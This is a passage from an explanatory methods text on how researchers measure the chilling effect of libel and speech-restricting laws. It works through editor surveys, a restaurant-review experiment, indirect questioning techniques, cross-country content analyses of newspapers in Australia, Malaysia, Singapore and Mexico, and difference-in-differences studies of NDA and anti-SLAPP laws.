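- **Strict liability**, under which it can owe damages however careful it was.

All four items concerned public officials. In the first, a citizens' group wants to buy an advertisement that calls a member of the city's planning board the "kingpin" of pornography in the area, and a staff member has confirmed that he owns several adult bookshops. The second is a news report of a council meeting at which a citizen calls the mayor the city's biggest slumlord. The mayor owns many rental properties, and inspectors have cited some of them for fairly minor violations. The third is an editorial that accuses the police chief of lying to the council, after months of stories in which officials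 said he had given the council misleading information. In the fourth, a humour columnist writes that a county administrator is so mean that he is building his own coffin and digging his own grave.

The editors returned 220 questionnaires, 206 of them usable. The table shows the share of editors whose willingness to publish fell when the legal standard became harsher than actual malice.

| Item | Less willing under negligence | Less willing under strict liability |
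|---|---|---|
| Pornography "kingpin" | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Slumlord mayor | 33.5% | 49.5% |
| Lying police chief | 29.6% | 42.2% |
| The administrator's coffin | 23.3% | 35.9% |

Under strict liability, 71% of the editors were less willing to publish at least one of the four items, and 12% were less willing to publish all four.

These figures count any fall, so an editor who went from 10 to 9 counts as much as one who went from 10 to 4, although the first would presumably still print the story. A more demanding measure is the share of editors who were "absolutely willing" to publish. That share fell by 13.6 to 28.7 percentage points, depending on the item, when strict liability replaced actual malice.

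Editors who leaned towards publication without being certain tended to lower their scores the most. For the story about the mayor, those who had given it 7 to 9 under actual malice lowered their score by an average of 3.2 points under strict liability, while those who had given it 10 lowered theirs by 2.2. Those who had given it 1 to 3 lowered theirs by only 1.1, but an editor who starts at 2 can't go down by more than 2. The advertisement was an exception, since the few editors who had given it a 10 lowered their scores the most, by an average of 5.7 points.

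The result for the joke about the coffin may be the most suggestive. The defamation lawyers whom Renas and colleagues consulted agreed almost unanimously that a paper could print it, and no sensible reader would take it as a statement of fact. Yet more than a third of the editors became less willing to run it under strict liability, so the rule seems to deter more than it was meant to. The advertisement is more doubtful evidence of a harmful chill, because several of the lawyers advised against printing it as written.

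Papers that had faced a libel suit in the previous 15 years without paying damages reacted more strongly to a harsher rule than papers that had never faced one. Among papers that had faced a suit, those that had paid damages reacted less. Renas and colleagues also found that papers that had paid damages were less willing to publish under the existing rule, and concluded that these papers had probably become cautious already. That could reconcile their results with Massing's finding that such papers were especially sensitive. If so, a newsroom that fear has already made very cautious can seem almost unaffected when a researcher asks how it would respond to a harsher rule. The individual estimates are fairly noisy, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

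Editors' predictions of their own behaviour may be unreliable, because a brave or timid answer on a questionnaire has no consequences for them. The instructions also told the editors that the survey was about how liability rules affect decisions to publish, and explained which rule made it easiest to win damages. Each editor then marked the three rules one after another for the same story. Even an editor who rarely thinks about liability could see that the researchers expected three different answers.

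Researchers could avoid this by giving each editor only one rule, chosen at random, and comparing the groups. But splitting the 206 editors three ways would make the estimates less precise. The margin of error on a difference between two groups could be as wide as 17 percentage points, so a moderate chilling effect would be hard to detect.

The survey also doesn't provide the hard facts that Justice White found lacking. His complaint was about lawsuits by private citizens, and all the people in the four items held public positions.

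### The editors who didn't reply

Only 12.2% of the editors supplied a usable questionnaire. Renas and colleagues checked that the respondents resembled American dailies as a whole in circulation and region, but they could still have differed from other editors in how fearful they were. Fearful editors may have been keener to reply than relaxed ones, or warier of putting their fears in writing. The researchers thought that fearful editors might exaggerate the effect and proud ones might play it down, and that these biases would at least partly offset each other. That may be so, but the data don't show whether the two biases were similar in size.

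It is possible to work out the most that non-response could have done. Take the 49.5% who became less willing to publish the story about the mayor, and suppose first that none of the missing editors would have, and then that all of them would have:

lowest possible share = 0.122 × 0.495 = 0.06

highest possible share = 0.122 × 0.495 + 0.878 = 0.94

So the true share for all American dailies could be anywhere from about 6% to 94% if we assume nothing about the missing editors. The usual margin of error, which treats the 206 as a random sample, gives a range of about 43% to 56%. That range accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for editors choosing whether to take part.

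The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of people who didn't reply. To keep the gap within 20 percentage points, a researcher needs replies from at least 80% of the people she approaches, whether she approaches 50 or 5,000. Sending the same questionnaire to more newspapers would therefore have made little difference if 88% of editors had still ignored it.

The extreme cases are hard to believe. It would be odd if half of the editors who replied were sensitive to liability rules and none of the others were. A researcher might reasonably assume that the share among editors who didn't reply was between 25% and 75%, which would put the overall share between 28% and 72%. That range is still wide, but it excludes the possibility that hardly anyone is affected, and readers who dislike the assumption can substitute their own. The researcher could also telephone a random selection of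 the editors who hadn't replied and press them for an answer. Even 50 such interviews might be more useful than replies from another 200 volunteers.

### An experiment with restaurant reviews

Bedi objects to asking people what they would do. In one of Penney's surveys, internet users overwhelmingly said they would hold back in hypothetical situations such as government surveillance or a personal legal threat. Bedi attributes this result partly to self-reporting bias, in which people describe themselves as they imagine they are or would like to appear. The alternative is to impose a real restriction and read what people write.

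Bedi recruited 318 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each of them to review a terrible experience with a restaurant or other food seller. A randomly chosen 100 could write what they liked. Another 106 were forbidden to use ten words, including "putrid", "vile" and some common swear words. The remaining 112 were given a vaguer rule against foul, racially charged or offensive language. Anyone who broke a rule would lose the $2 fee.

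In a pilot test without restrictions, nobody used the forbidden words or any language that the vaguer rule would cover. The rules should therefore not have affected people who knew exactly what was allowed. If the reviews changed anyway, participants were avoiding more than the rules required.

Software scored each review for positive and negative language. On a combined measure of tone, where a higher score is more positive, the average was 23.9 with no restriction, 29.2 with the word list and 34.6 with the vague rule. But the average scores for negative language were about the same, at 2.52, 2.35 and 2.44. Outside readers also found the three sets of reviews equally persuasive. Bedi concludes that the chilling effect exists but may matter much less than lawyers suppose, because it slightly changed people's style but not their message.

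One of the published statistics appears to be wrong. Bedi reports a statistically significant difference in tone between the unrestricted group and the word-list group, with a p-value of 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But the difference between the word-list group and the vague-rule group was slightly larger, the groups were of similar size, and the p-value was 0.28. Recalculating the first p-value from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.15, or about 0.32 with a standard correction for comparing three groups, so 0.032 may be a misprint for 0.32.

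If so, only the vague rule clearly changed how people wrote. That result would fit the traditional theory fairly well, because the theory attributes chilling to uncertainty and a list of ten words leaves none.

The finding that negative language didn't change is also less precise than it sounds. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with no fall under the vague rule, but also with a fall of about a fifth.

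A larger difficulty is that participants couldn't choose silence. They had to write at least 75 characters arguing the negative side of a subject Bedi had chosen, whereas an editor who fears a libel suit can run a piece on parking charges instead. The editor's risk also comes from the accusation itself, and a politer version of "the councillor steered the contract to his brother" is still defamatory. Bedi's participants could obey the rules and still say that the food was awful, and they stood to lose only $2, far less than a libel suit can cost.

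The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a vague rule about manners by becoming a little nicer, but weaker evidence about whether they drop true accusations when publishing could ruin the accuser. A closer test would let participants decline to write or choose among several subjects, and would attach the penalty to a factual claim they might be unable to prove. The stakes would have to remain small for ethical reasons, so the results would probably still understate the effect of a serious threat.

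### Questions that hide the individual answer

If people won't admit to self-censorship, a researcher can use a randomised response survey, in which no single reply reveals whether that person self-censored. Each person uses a coin, a die or something similar to decide how to answer, and the researcher doesn't see the outcome.

Suppose, in an invented survey, that 1,000 journalists each roll a die in private. The question is whether they have ever dropped a story they believed to be true because they feared a lawsuit. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes" and anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no", whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. The researcher can't tell an honest "yes" from a forced one, but she knows how many forced ones to expect:

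share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × share who have dropped a story

If 30% say yes, the share who have dropped a story is (0.30 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 20%. The protection widens the margin of error to about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the same people had answered a direct question honestly. She would need about three times as many journalists to bring it down to 2.5.

The protection is also incomplete. A journalist who says "yes" in this survey has a 56% chance of having dropped a story, compared with 20% for journalists in general. Some people may dislike the procedure for that reason, and those who have never dropped a story may refuse to give a false "yes" when the die requires it. If half of the people who roll a 1 say "no" instead, only about 22% of the sample will say "yes", and the researcher will estimate that 7.5% have dropped a story when the true figure is 20%.

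A list experiment avoids the die. The researcher divides people at random into two groups and shows the first a list of harmless statements, such as "I have covered an election" and "I have worked abroad". The second group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. People report only how many of the statements are true of them, without saying which. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should contribute the same average to both, and the sensitive one should account for the difference:

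estimated share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

In an invented example with 500 people in each group, the average counts are 2.31 and 2.10, so the estimate is 0.21, or 21%. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, and the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 33%. If the same 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly, the interval would have been about 18.5% to 23.5%. The list experiment would need about 24,000 people to produce an interval that narrow.

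This is a serious problem in small professions. If Renas and colleagues had used a list experiment with the same spread of answers, their margin of error with 206 editors would have been 27 percentage points. If all 1,688 editors had replied, it would still have been almost 10.

The method also works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and if people count honestly. They are most likely to give a false count when every statement is true of them, because reporting the maximum would reveal their secret. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

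A researcher can ask a third group the question directly and compare the results to estimate how many people conceal their self-censorship when asked openly. In the invented example, if 10% of another 500 people said yes when asked directly, the gap would be 11 points. Its confidence interval would run from about −2 to 24, so the researcher couldn't rule out that everyone had been candid.

Neither method does much to stop people from exaggerating. A campaigner who wants the survey to show a large chilling effect can add one to her count as easily as she can tick "yes". Indirect questions also don't help with journalists who never reply or who avoid a subject out of habit. An editor who has never thought of investigating the council will honestly leave the sensitive statement out of her count. A researcher is more likely to notice the stories that editor is missing by looking at what similar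 papers print under a different law.

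## Comparing what is published under different laws

A researcher can compare what newspaper editors print under stricter and more lenient libel laws. Suppose a paper under the more lenient law regularly accuses councillors of favouring their relatives, and a paper under the stricter law never does. Either councillors in the second town favour their relatives less, or something is keeping such accusations out of its paper, which could be the libel law or another cause.

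Media researchers call this method content analysis, which means counting specified features of published material according to fixed rules. A comparison between legal systems goes roughly like this:

1. Choose outlets that are alike in most ways except the law they work under, and take the same dates from each.
2. Define a kind of statement that the law makes risky, precisely enough to count. "Critical journalism" is too vague, but "an accusation that would lower an identifiable person's reputation" is usable.
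3. Have someone read every item and mark the ones that contain such a statement. This is called coding.
4. Divide the number of marked items by the number read, so that a thick newspaper doesn't look braver than a thin one.
5. Look for other differences between the places that could have produced the same gap.

The first four steps are laborious but fairly straightforward. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth.

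Dent and Kenyon (2004) applied the method to more than 1,400 Australian and American newspaper articles in *Defamation law's chilling effect*. Libel plaintiffs face much heavier burdens in the United States than in Australia, so if the law deters accusations, Australian papers should print fewer of them. The American articles did contain apparently defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate. Australian papers seemed especially reluctant to make allegations about corporate affairs, and some American articles included far more extreme commentary than anything in the Australian sample.

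A threefold gap is large, and it is in the direction the theory predicts. But Dent and Kenyon's 1,400 articles came from only two legal systems. Reading another 10,000 articles would measure the gap more precisely without helping to explain it, because American and Australian newspapers would still differ in other ways besides the law. For example, the extreme commentary in American newspapers may appear because libel law there encourages a less restrained style of debate, as Dent and Kenyon suggest, or because American columnists are ruder for some other reason.

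### Two weeks in three countries

Kenyon (2010), in *Investigating Chilling Effects*, added more places to compare. He sampled two daily newspapers each from Australia, Malaysia and Singapore, along with Malaysiakini, an independent Malaysian news site that sells subscriptions. The sample contained 2,617 items from 18 to 31 March 2007, when none of the countries had a general election or a major festival. It covered the first five pages of news in each paper, plus opinion pieces, editorials and letters.

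Kenyon used the legal definition of defamation to decide what to count. The test in all three countries comes from English law and is easy to meet, so almost any criticism of an identifiable person or organisation qualifies, however well founded. A high rate therefore means that a newspaper prints a lot of criticism, not that it is breaking the law or getting its facts wrong.

The coder recorded each item's targets, Kenyon's term for those it attacked. The last two columns below count only politicians and parties from the outlet's own country, and the rates per 100 items are calculated from his totals.

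| Outlets | Items coded | Items with a defamatory target | Domestic political targets | Per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian newspapers | 1,013 | 28.7% | 183 | 18.1 |
| Malaysian newspapers | 666 | 17.1% | 28 | 4.2 |
| Malaysiakini | 268 | 26.8% | 48 | 17.9 |
| Singaporean newspapers | 670 | 18.8% | 3 | 0.4 |

On the broader measure, the countries aren't very far apart. The Australian rate is about one and a half times the Singaporean one, and newspapers under the same law can differ by more than that. In Singapore, 24.4% of items in the English-language *Straits Times* had defamatory targets, compared with 12.5% in the Malay-language *Berita Harian*, which belongs to the same company. The two Malaysian newspapers differ by almost as much, and the English-language paper again has the higher rate.

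The difference in attacks on domestic politicians is much harder to dismiss. If Singapore's newspapers had printed them at the Australian rate, the sample would have contained

670 × (183 ÷ 1,013) = 121 political targets.

It contained three, which leaves a gap of 118.

### Why 118 is not a count of suppressed statements

The figure of 118 counts targets rather than articles, and a single article can attack several people. The 291 Australian items that defamed anybody had 437 targets between them. This is one reason the figure doesn't show that Singapore's editors suppressed 118 statements in a fortnight, and Kenyon doesn't claim that they did.

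A more serious problem is that the Singaporean sample contained much more foreign news. About 60% of its defamatory targets were foreign, compared with 11% in Australia. The *Straits Times* pages mixed domestic and foreign stories, and the paper ran its lighter local news in a separate section that the coder didn't count. Kenyon says that section appeared to contain even fewer defamatory allegations. One way to allow for the difference is to consider only the 74 domestic targets in Singapore. In Australia 47% of domestic targets were political, and 47% of 74 is about 35, which makes the gap 32.

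That estimate may be too small, since fear could also have reduced the number of other domestic targets. A third possible standard is the Malaysian newspapers, whose owners also had close ties to government. At their rate, Singapore's papers would have had about 28 political targets, 25 more than the three they had. Three is still far too few to attribute to chance, but the estimated number of missing targets ranges from 25 to 118, depending on the standard the researcher chooses.

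None of these figures separates fear of legal action from other causes. Media ownership in Singapore was concentrated and closely aligned with political interests, so an editor might have avoided criticizing a minister to please her employer rather than because she feared legal action.

Countries also differ in how many accusations there are to report. More than 80% of the Australian allegations against politicians were general political criticism, such as insults between or within parties. Newspapers can get many of these by quoting one politician about another. In Singapore, 82 of the 84 elected members of parliament belonged to the governing party, so reporters had fewer rivals to quote. Kenyon gives this explanation a lot of weight. Malaysia and Singapore had broadly similar libel laws, media ownership and journalistic traditions, but Malaysia had a livelier opposition and more independent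 civic groups, and its newspapers printed about nine times as many attacks on politicians per item.

However, libel law may be one of the reasons the opposition was so weak. According to a count that Kenyon cites, defamation suits bankrupted 11 opposition politicians in Singapore in the 20 years to 1993, which made them ineligible for parliament. If libel law did weaken the opposition, a researcher who attributes the missing accusations to weak opposition, and subtracts them from the law's effect, will underestimate that effect. The lawsuits would have reduced newspaper criticism by removing people reporters might have quoted, even if no editor feared being sued.

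Honest government could also explain some of the gap. In 2008 Transparency International scored Singapore at 9.2 and Australia at 8.7 on a scale where 10 means that experts and survey respondents perceive no corruption. But only 11 of the 183 Australian political targets involved corruption allegations, so the gap would have been large even if Singapore had no corruption. The scores may also depend partly on what newspapers are willing to report, and Kenyon notes that research on Singapore's limited transparency might temper its high ranking.

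Finally, the results rest on one person's judgement. A single coder, an Australian law graduate of Malaysian background who was fluent in English and Malay, worked closely with Kenyon and marked every item. With a second coder, he could have measured how often two people reach the same verdict. In an invented check, two coders each mark 20 of the same 100 items as defamatory, and they agree about 90 of the 100. This sounds better than it is, because two people who each marked 20 items at random would agree about 68 of them on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

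kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

So the coders achieved 69% of the agreement that chance left available.

A coder who is too quick to call things defamatory will inflate every country's count, but the ratios may hardly change. Uneven errors are worse, for instance if the coder recognises a veiled insult to a Malaysian minister but misses one aimed at a Singaporean. Kenyon's coder knew all three countries well, which should have helped. It also seems very unlikely that anyone could miss enough attacks on Singapore's politicians to explain most of the gap.

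### What Malaysiakini adds

Malaysiakini and the Malaysian newspapers covered the same politicians during the same two weeks, under the same libel law. Malaysiakini published 17.9 attacks on domestic politicians per 100 items, almost exactly the Australian rate, while the newspapers published 4.2. Eight of Malaysiakini's 25 opinion pieces made defamatory statements about someone, compared with ten of the newspapers' 126.

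Comparing outlets within one country helps rule out the possibility that some made few allegations of corruption because there was little to report, which is harder to rule out when comparing countries. The website Malaysiakini made nine allegations of political corruption in 268 items, while Malaysian newspapers made two in 666. At the website's rate, the newspapers would have made about 22. Both were covering the same government, so an absence of corruption can't explain the difference.

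Libel law can't easily explain the difference between what Malaysian newspapers and websites published, since it applied to both. Investment companies linked to the ruling parties, or businessmen close to leading politicians, owned all the major newspapers. Print newspapers also needed a government licence and websites did not, so the law may have mattered a good deal through licensing rather than libel.

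Some of the gap probably reflects what the outlets cover. Malaysiakini mainly published domestic politics and public affairs, and only four of its 120 defamatory targets were foreign. A general newspaper also covers other subjects in its first five pages. Comparing attacks per article about Malaysian politics would be fairer, but it would understate self-censorship at a newspaper that avoids politics out of fear.

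Governments usually get more coverage than their opponents, so one would expect journalists to criticise them more. Among the targets of criticism in Australian newspapers, 134 were from the government and 49 from the opposition. Malaysiakini had 36 and 12, but the Malaysian newspapers had 14 of each. Public bodies and officials made up a third of the Malaysian newspapers' domestic targets, compared with about 6% in Australia. Malaysian editors seem to have been able to criticise a government department more easily than the minister in charge of it.

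Favouritism towards the owners' allies would produce this pattern. A general fear of libel suits wouldn't, because opposition politicians and named officials can sue too, but a selective fear would if editors believe that people in power are more likely to sue and to win. Kenyon quotes the legal scholar Tey Tsun Hang, who wrote that no leader of Singapore's governing party had ever lost a defamation action against an opposition leader in the country's courts. If judges apply the same rule differently depending on the plaintiff, comparing the text of libel laws will miss much of what editors are afraid of.

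None of this shows that libel law was harmless in Malaysia. Other research that Kenyon cites found that defamation was one of the two main worries of the country's online news outlets. Malaysiakini might have published even more under a less strict law.

### Mexican states and their criminal codes

Mexico has more legal systems to compare within a single country. Its federal government decriminalised defamation in 2007, but each of the 31 states has its own criminal code, and 21 of these codes still penalised offences against reputation during at least part of 2011–2013. In Nuevo León, a person who committed all three main offences could face up to ten years in prison, while other states had no such penalties.

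In *Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption*, Stanig (2015) analysed the content of local newspapers to test whether these differences affected reporting on misconduct by public officials. He measured legal repression by the prison terms in the state codes and found that newspapers gave corruption significantly less attention in states with more repressive defamation laws. Salazar Rebolledo (2019), in *Aliados estratégicos y los límites de la censura*, summarises Stanig's estimate as a loss of up to one critical article a day in the states with the longest prison terms.

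A simple comparison of states could still be misleading. A governor who dominates his state might push harsh laws through the legislature and also buy friendly coverage with government advertising. Newspapers would then be quieter where the law is harsh, but partly because of the advertising, so the comparison would overstate the law's effect. It would understate the effect if legislators lengthened prison terms because newspapers kept exposing their misconduct, since the harshest laws would then be in states with unusually bold newspapers.

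Stanig addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects the severity of the law but has no other connection with what newspapers print. It lets a researcher use only the variation in the law that is unrelated to governors' advertising budgets or legislators' grudges.

In an invented example, all the states of a federation copied their criminal codes from one of two handbooks a century ago, and each state used whichever handbook its printer happened to have. States that used the first handbook now have an average maximum sentence of six years for defamation, and those that used the second have an average of two. Newspapers in the first group print ten corruption stories a month and those in the second print 14. Dividing the difference in stories by the difference in sentences gives the estimated effect:

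(10 − 14) ÷ (6 − 2) = −1 story a month for each additional year of prison.

This works only if the choice of handbook had no other effect on reporting. If the first handbook also made it a crime to leak government records, the researcher would blame defamation law for the absence of stories that the secrecy law had prevented. The data usually can't show whether such an effect exists, so readers have to judge whether the instrument is plausible. Stanig's instrumental-variable models supported the view that harsh laws caused the lower coverage. His study provides the strongest evidence in this section that defamation law in particular was responsible, though it still depends on the assumption that his instrument had no other effect on coverage.

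### Convictions and allies

Salazar Rebolledo thought that what the codes said mattered less than whether courts used them. She also wanted to know why some newspapers stay critical under repressive laws. She took the two newspapers with the highest circulation in each of the 31 states and, for each year from 2011 to 2013, picked seven random dates, one for each day of the week. She found 1,217 of the 1,302 issues and classified one headline from each. About 14% of the headlines criticised the state government or its policies, or reported a problem in the state.

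She measured legal intimidation by the number of people the state's courts had sentenced for offences against reputation in the year before each headline. Nayarit averaged about 20 such people a year and had no critical headlines in the sample. But she found hardly any other state with many convictions and little criticism, or with few convictions and much criticism. The severity of the penalties alone didn't predict silence either. Nuevo León, with its ten-year maximum, was among the four states with the most critical headlines. Two of the others, Jalisco and Sinaloa, had repealed their penalties in 2011.

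Her explanation was that newspapers can resist legal threats if they have allies. She compared states that had two such allies, an opposition-controlled legislature and a judiciary that was formally fairly independent, with states that lacked at least one of them. In states lacking at least one, each additional person sentenced multiplied the odds of a critical headline by 0.892, a fall of about 11%. (The odds are the probability that a headline is critical divided by the probability that it isn't.) In states with both, the multiplier was 1.023, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. With ten people sentenced, her model's estimated probability of a critical headline was 7% in states lacking at least one ally and 15% in states with both.

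Salazar Rebolledo's conclusion that convictions silence the press only where these allies are absent is plausible, but her results don't establish it. She had only 280 headlines from states with both allies, and the 95% confidence interval for their figure runs from about 0.76 to 1.39, which easily includes 0.892, the figure for the other states. If the true effect were the same in both groups, a difference at least as large as the one she found would still occur about 40% of the time. The evidence that convictions are associated with less criticism in states without allies is firmer, though it would be worth repeating the analysis without Nayarit to see how much the result depends on that one state.

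As Stanig had pointed out, a count of convictions, like a count of libel cases, can't distinguish a free press from a completely terrified one. Prison terms in the code don't have this problem, but they include penalties that everyone knows are not enforced. Salazar Rebolledo acknowledged that her figures also didn't distinguish journalists from other defendants or exclude private quarrels.

Neither measure captures violence. A companion study, *Strategic Allies and the Survival of Critical Media under Repressive Conditions* (Salazar, 2019), used records from the campaign group Article 19, which attributed 230 attacks on the press between 2011 and 2013 to government officials. Veracruz had the most, with 34, although it had repealed its criminal defamation offences in 2011. A researcher who looked only at prison terms would have classed it among the country's freest states. Salazar found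 that such attacks also deterred critical front-page headlines. Her study of convictions adjusted for gun homicides but not for officials' attacks on journalists, so some of the silence she associated with the courts may have been due to violence.

Legal threats also change, so a measure designed for one period can miss those of the next. A table of prison terms for defamation, for example, would include none of the following threats to journalists in Mexico. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) has documented civil suits for "moral damages" there since 2016, when a court in Mexico City removed the limit on the compensation plaintiffs could seek. CPJ also cites a count by Article 19's Mexican office of at least 158 journalists who faced libel suits over five years. LatAm Journalism Review's *Politicians and officials in Mexico using laws to intimidate media* describes prosecutors charging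 a journalist with terrorism over his reporting, and a judge forbidding a newspaper to mention a governor unless a court monitor had reviewed the text.

### Patterns that point to libel law

A difference between what is published in two places is better evidence about libel law if it has features that the law would produce and other causes wouldn't. The most obvious such feature is that the difference depends on who can sue. In Kenyon's sample, Singapore's newspapers printed 113 defamatory allegations against foreign targets, so their editors didn't avoid criticism in general. Foreigners may be less likely to sue in Singapore, but they also have less influence over the newspapers' owners, so either libel law or the owners could explain this pattern.

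Australian companies would provide a sharper test. Since 2006 most of them have been unable to sue for defamation, but their directors still can. If fear of libel shapes business reporting, Australian newspapers should be fairly willing to accuse a company of wrongdoing but noticeably vaguer about which director was responsible. An editor who only fears losing the company's advertising has little reason to make that distinction.

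It also matters whether the missing items could have defamed anyone. Libel law should suppress a headline that accuses the governor of protecting murderers much more than one that reports rising murders and blames nobody. Salazar Rebolledo counted both kinds as critical, so her main result can't show whether convictions mostly discouraged accusations or made newspapers more reluctant to print any bad news. Analysing the two kinds separately could help distinguish these effects.

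The kind of protection that helps may also indicate whether legal threats and violence are separate causes of self-censorship. Independent judges ought to matter more to a newspaper facing prosecution than to one facing violence. In Salazar Rebolledo's study, legal intimidation was associated with less criticism whether or not a state had many human rights organisations, but in her study of violence, such organisations were among the allies that seemed to help. If larger studies confirmed that independent judges reduce the effect of legal threats and that active human rights organisations reduce the effect of violence, it would be reasonable to treat the two threats as separate causes.

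Even a comparison with all of these features could mislead if the places had always differed in some way that nobody measured. Following the same newspapers over time helps, because a longstanding local taste for polite journalism can't explain a sudden change. Machine Learning for Peace's *Press Freedom and Reporting on Corruption* (2025) does this, using software to classify tens of millions of articles from 62 developing countries and tracking how coverage of corruption changes from month to month as governments restrict the press. Software can classify far more articles than Kenyon's coder could, but it may be worse at recognising veiled accusations, which journalists are likely to use more when open ones become dangerous.

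## Measuring what happens when the law changes

A newspaper's coverage can change for reasons unrelated to the law. A corruption scandal, for example, could produce a run of critical stories in the same year a legislature passes an anti-SLAPP law. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, in which they also follow newspapers in places where the law stayed the same and use the change there to estimate how coverage would have changed without the new law.

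In an invented example, newspapers in states that pass a law protecting speakers print 40 critical stories per 1,000 before the law and 52 after it. Over the same years, newspapers in other states go from 42 to 46. The estimated effect is

(52 − 40) − (46 − 42) = 12 − 4 = 8 stories per 1,000.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 12, and a comparison of the two groups after the law would have given 6.

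The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that critical stories in the first group would also have risen by 4 without the law. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can look for signs that the assumption is wrong.

The most common check is an event-time plot, which graphs the gap between the groups in each year before and after the law. In the example, the gap is −2 just before the law and +6 after it. If the gap had been −2 for the previous five years, the whole change of 8 would look like an effect of the law. But if it had been rising by 2 a year, from −6 to −4 to −2, it would probably have reached 0 without the law, and the law's effect would be 6.

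Researchers can also try a placebo date. They pretend the law passed two years early and use only data from before the real law, so they should find an effect of about zero. In another placebo test, they assign the law to states at random to see how large a difference luck can produce. If one state out of 20 passed a law and its change was the largest of the 20, luck alone would produce that result 5% of the time. Reading a million more articles wouldn't lower that figure, because there would still be only 20 states.

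A third check uses a topic the law shouldn't affect. Foreign governments hardly ever sue local newspapers, so an anti-SLAPP law should make little difference to how often newspapers criticize them. If such criticism rose by 3 more stories per 1,000 in the states with the law than in the states without it, newspapers in the states with the law were probably becoming more critical in general, and the estimate should come down from 8 to 5.

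Comparisons between states can also be distorted when the states pass their laws in different years. Suppose a law that one state passed in 1995 is still adding critical stories in 2000, when a second state passes its own. A researcher who uses the first state as the comparison will subtract part of the first law's effect from the second's. Recent studies avoid this by comparing each state only with states that haven't yet passed a law.

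### Speech before and after

The most direct studies count what people say. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) uses millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois prohibited employers from using non-disclosure agreements to conceal unlawful conduct at work. Sockin and colleagues reasoned that the legal risk of breaking such an agreement makes workers less willing to share bad news, so their reviews should become more negative once the risk falls.

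They did. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from Sojourner's employer, gives these results:

- the average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings;
- mentions of harassment rose by 24%;
- the "Cons" section of reviews grew about 8% longer, while the "Pros" section stayed the same length;
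- reviewers became less likely to conceal aspects of their identity.

The "Pros" section serves as an unaffected topic. If workers in the three states had simply started to write longer reviews, that section should have grown too. The change in anonymity also suggests that workers became less afraid of retaliation, since anger alone would give them no obvious reason to reveal more about themselves.

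Even a 6% fall in the average rating could mean that many workers had been keeping quiet. If the average was 3.5 stars and those workers would have given 1.5 (both figures are invented), they would have to write about one in ten of the new reviews to lower the average by 6%.

The main rival explanation is the #MeToo movement, which prompted the laws and could have encouraged workers in the same states to write about harassment regardless of their contracts. Negative information increased particularly in industries where non-disclosure agreements are more common, which fits the contract explanation better, unless those industries also had more harassment to report. With only three states, it would be hard to rule out the effect of #MeToo completely. The laws also strengthened workers' protection against retaliation, so the study can't fully separate fear of breaching a contract from fear of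 losing a job.

Not all of the earlier silence was self-censorship, since some workers had signed agreements that covered the conduct they later described. The totals don't show how many had done so.

Workers also seem to have spoken up outside Glassdoor. In a 2022 version of the study, Sockin and colleagues reported more work-related complaints to federal agencies. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that found a substantial increase in whistleblower-initiated inspections by the federal workplace safety agency. These results make it less likely that the change in reviews was due to something specific to Glassdoor, though #MeToo could have encouraged complaints as well.

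Researchers can also make this comparison when a government makes speech more dangerous. Machine Learning for Peace, a project at the University of Pennsylvania's DevLab, looked for unusually large annual falls in countries' scores on the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index. It found 46, and attributed falls in 15 countries to new laws and in four to changes in how the government regulated the media, such as a new head of Cameroon's communications council. It then compared corruption coverage in the 18 months before and after each change. Coverage fell consistently after the regulatory changes but showed no clear pattern after the new laws.

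One possible reason is that passing a bill can take much longer than replacing a regulator. If editors became cautious while parliament was still debating the bill, part of the fall would come before the official date, and the comparison would miss it.

But the regulatory changes may not have caused all of the fall that followed them. All four came when corruption was taking up a growing share of the news. If a scandal raised that share from 2% to 5% and the government then replaced the regulator, the share might be back at 2% a year later just because the scandal was over. The report describes no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the regulator. A better test would compare these cases with countries that had similar scandals and left their regulators alone.

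### What critics did after anti-SLAPP laws

American states have passed many more anti-SLAPP laws than restrictions on non-disclosure agreements. *When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2025) counts 40 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have passed anti-SLAPP laws since 1992. It gives the example of Sharper Image, a retailer that sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* in 2003 for saying that its air purifier didn't work. A court dismissed the case the next year under California's law and awarded the publisher $525,000 in legal fees.

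Guernsey and colleagues found that after a state passed such a law, firms headquartered there received more negative news coverage and worse ratings on Glassdoor. Other studies they cite also found more negative employee reviews and media coverage. This is fairly good evidence that the laws change what people say about companies. It doesn't show that the additional criticism was true, since a law that makes honest reviews cheaper to defend may also encourage dishonest ones.

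### Working backwards from consequences

Many researchers who study anti-SLAPP laws are less interested in speech than in what it does to companies. They measure share prices, pollution or construction, and treat a change as a sign that critics have become freer to speak. This requires several things to happen in turn:

1. The law makes potential critics feel safer.
2. They publish more, or companies expect them to.
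3. Companies or investors respond.
4. The response changes the thing the researcher measures.

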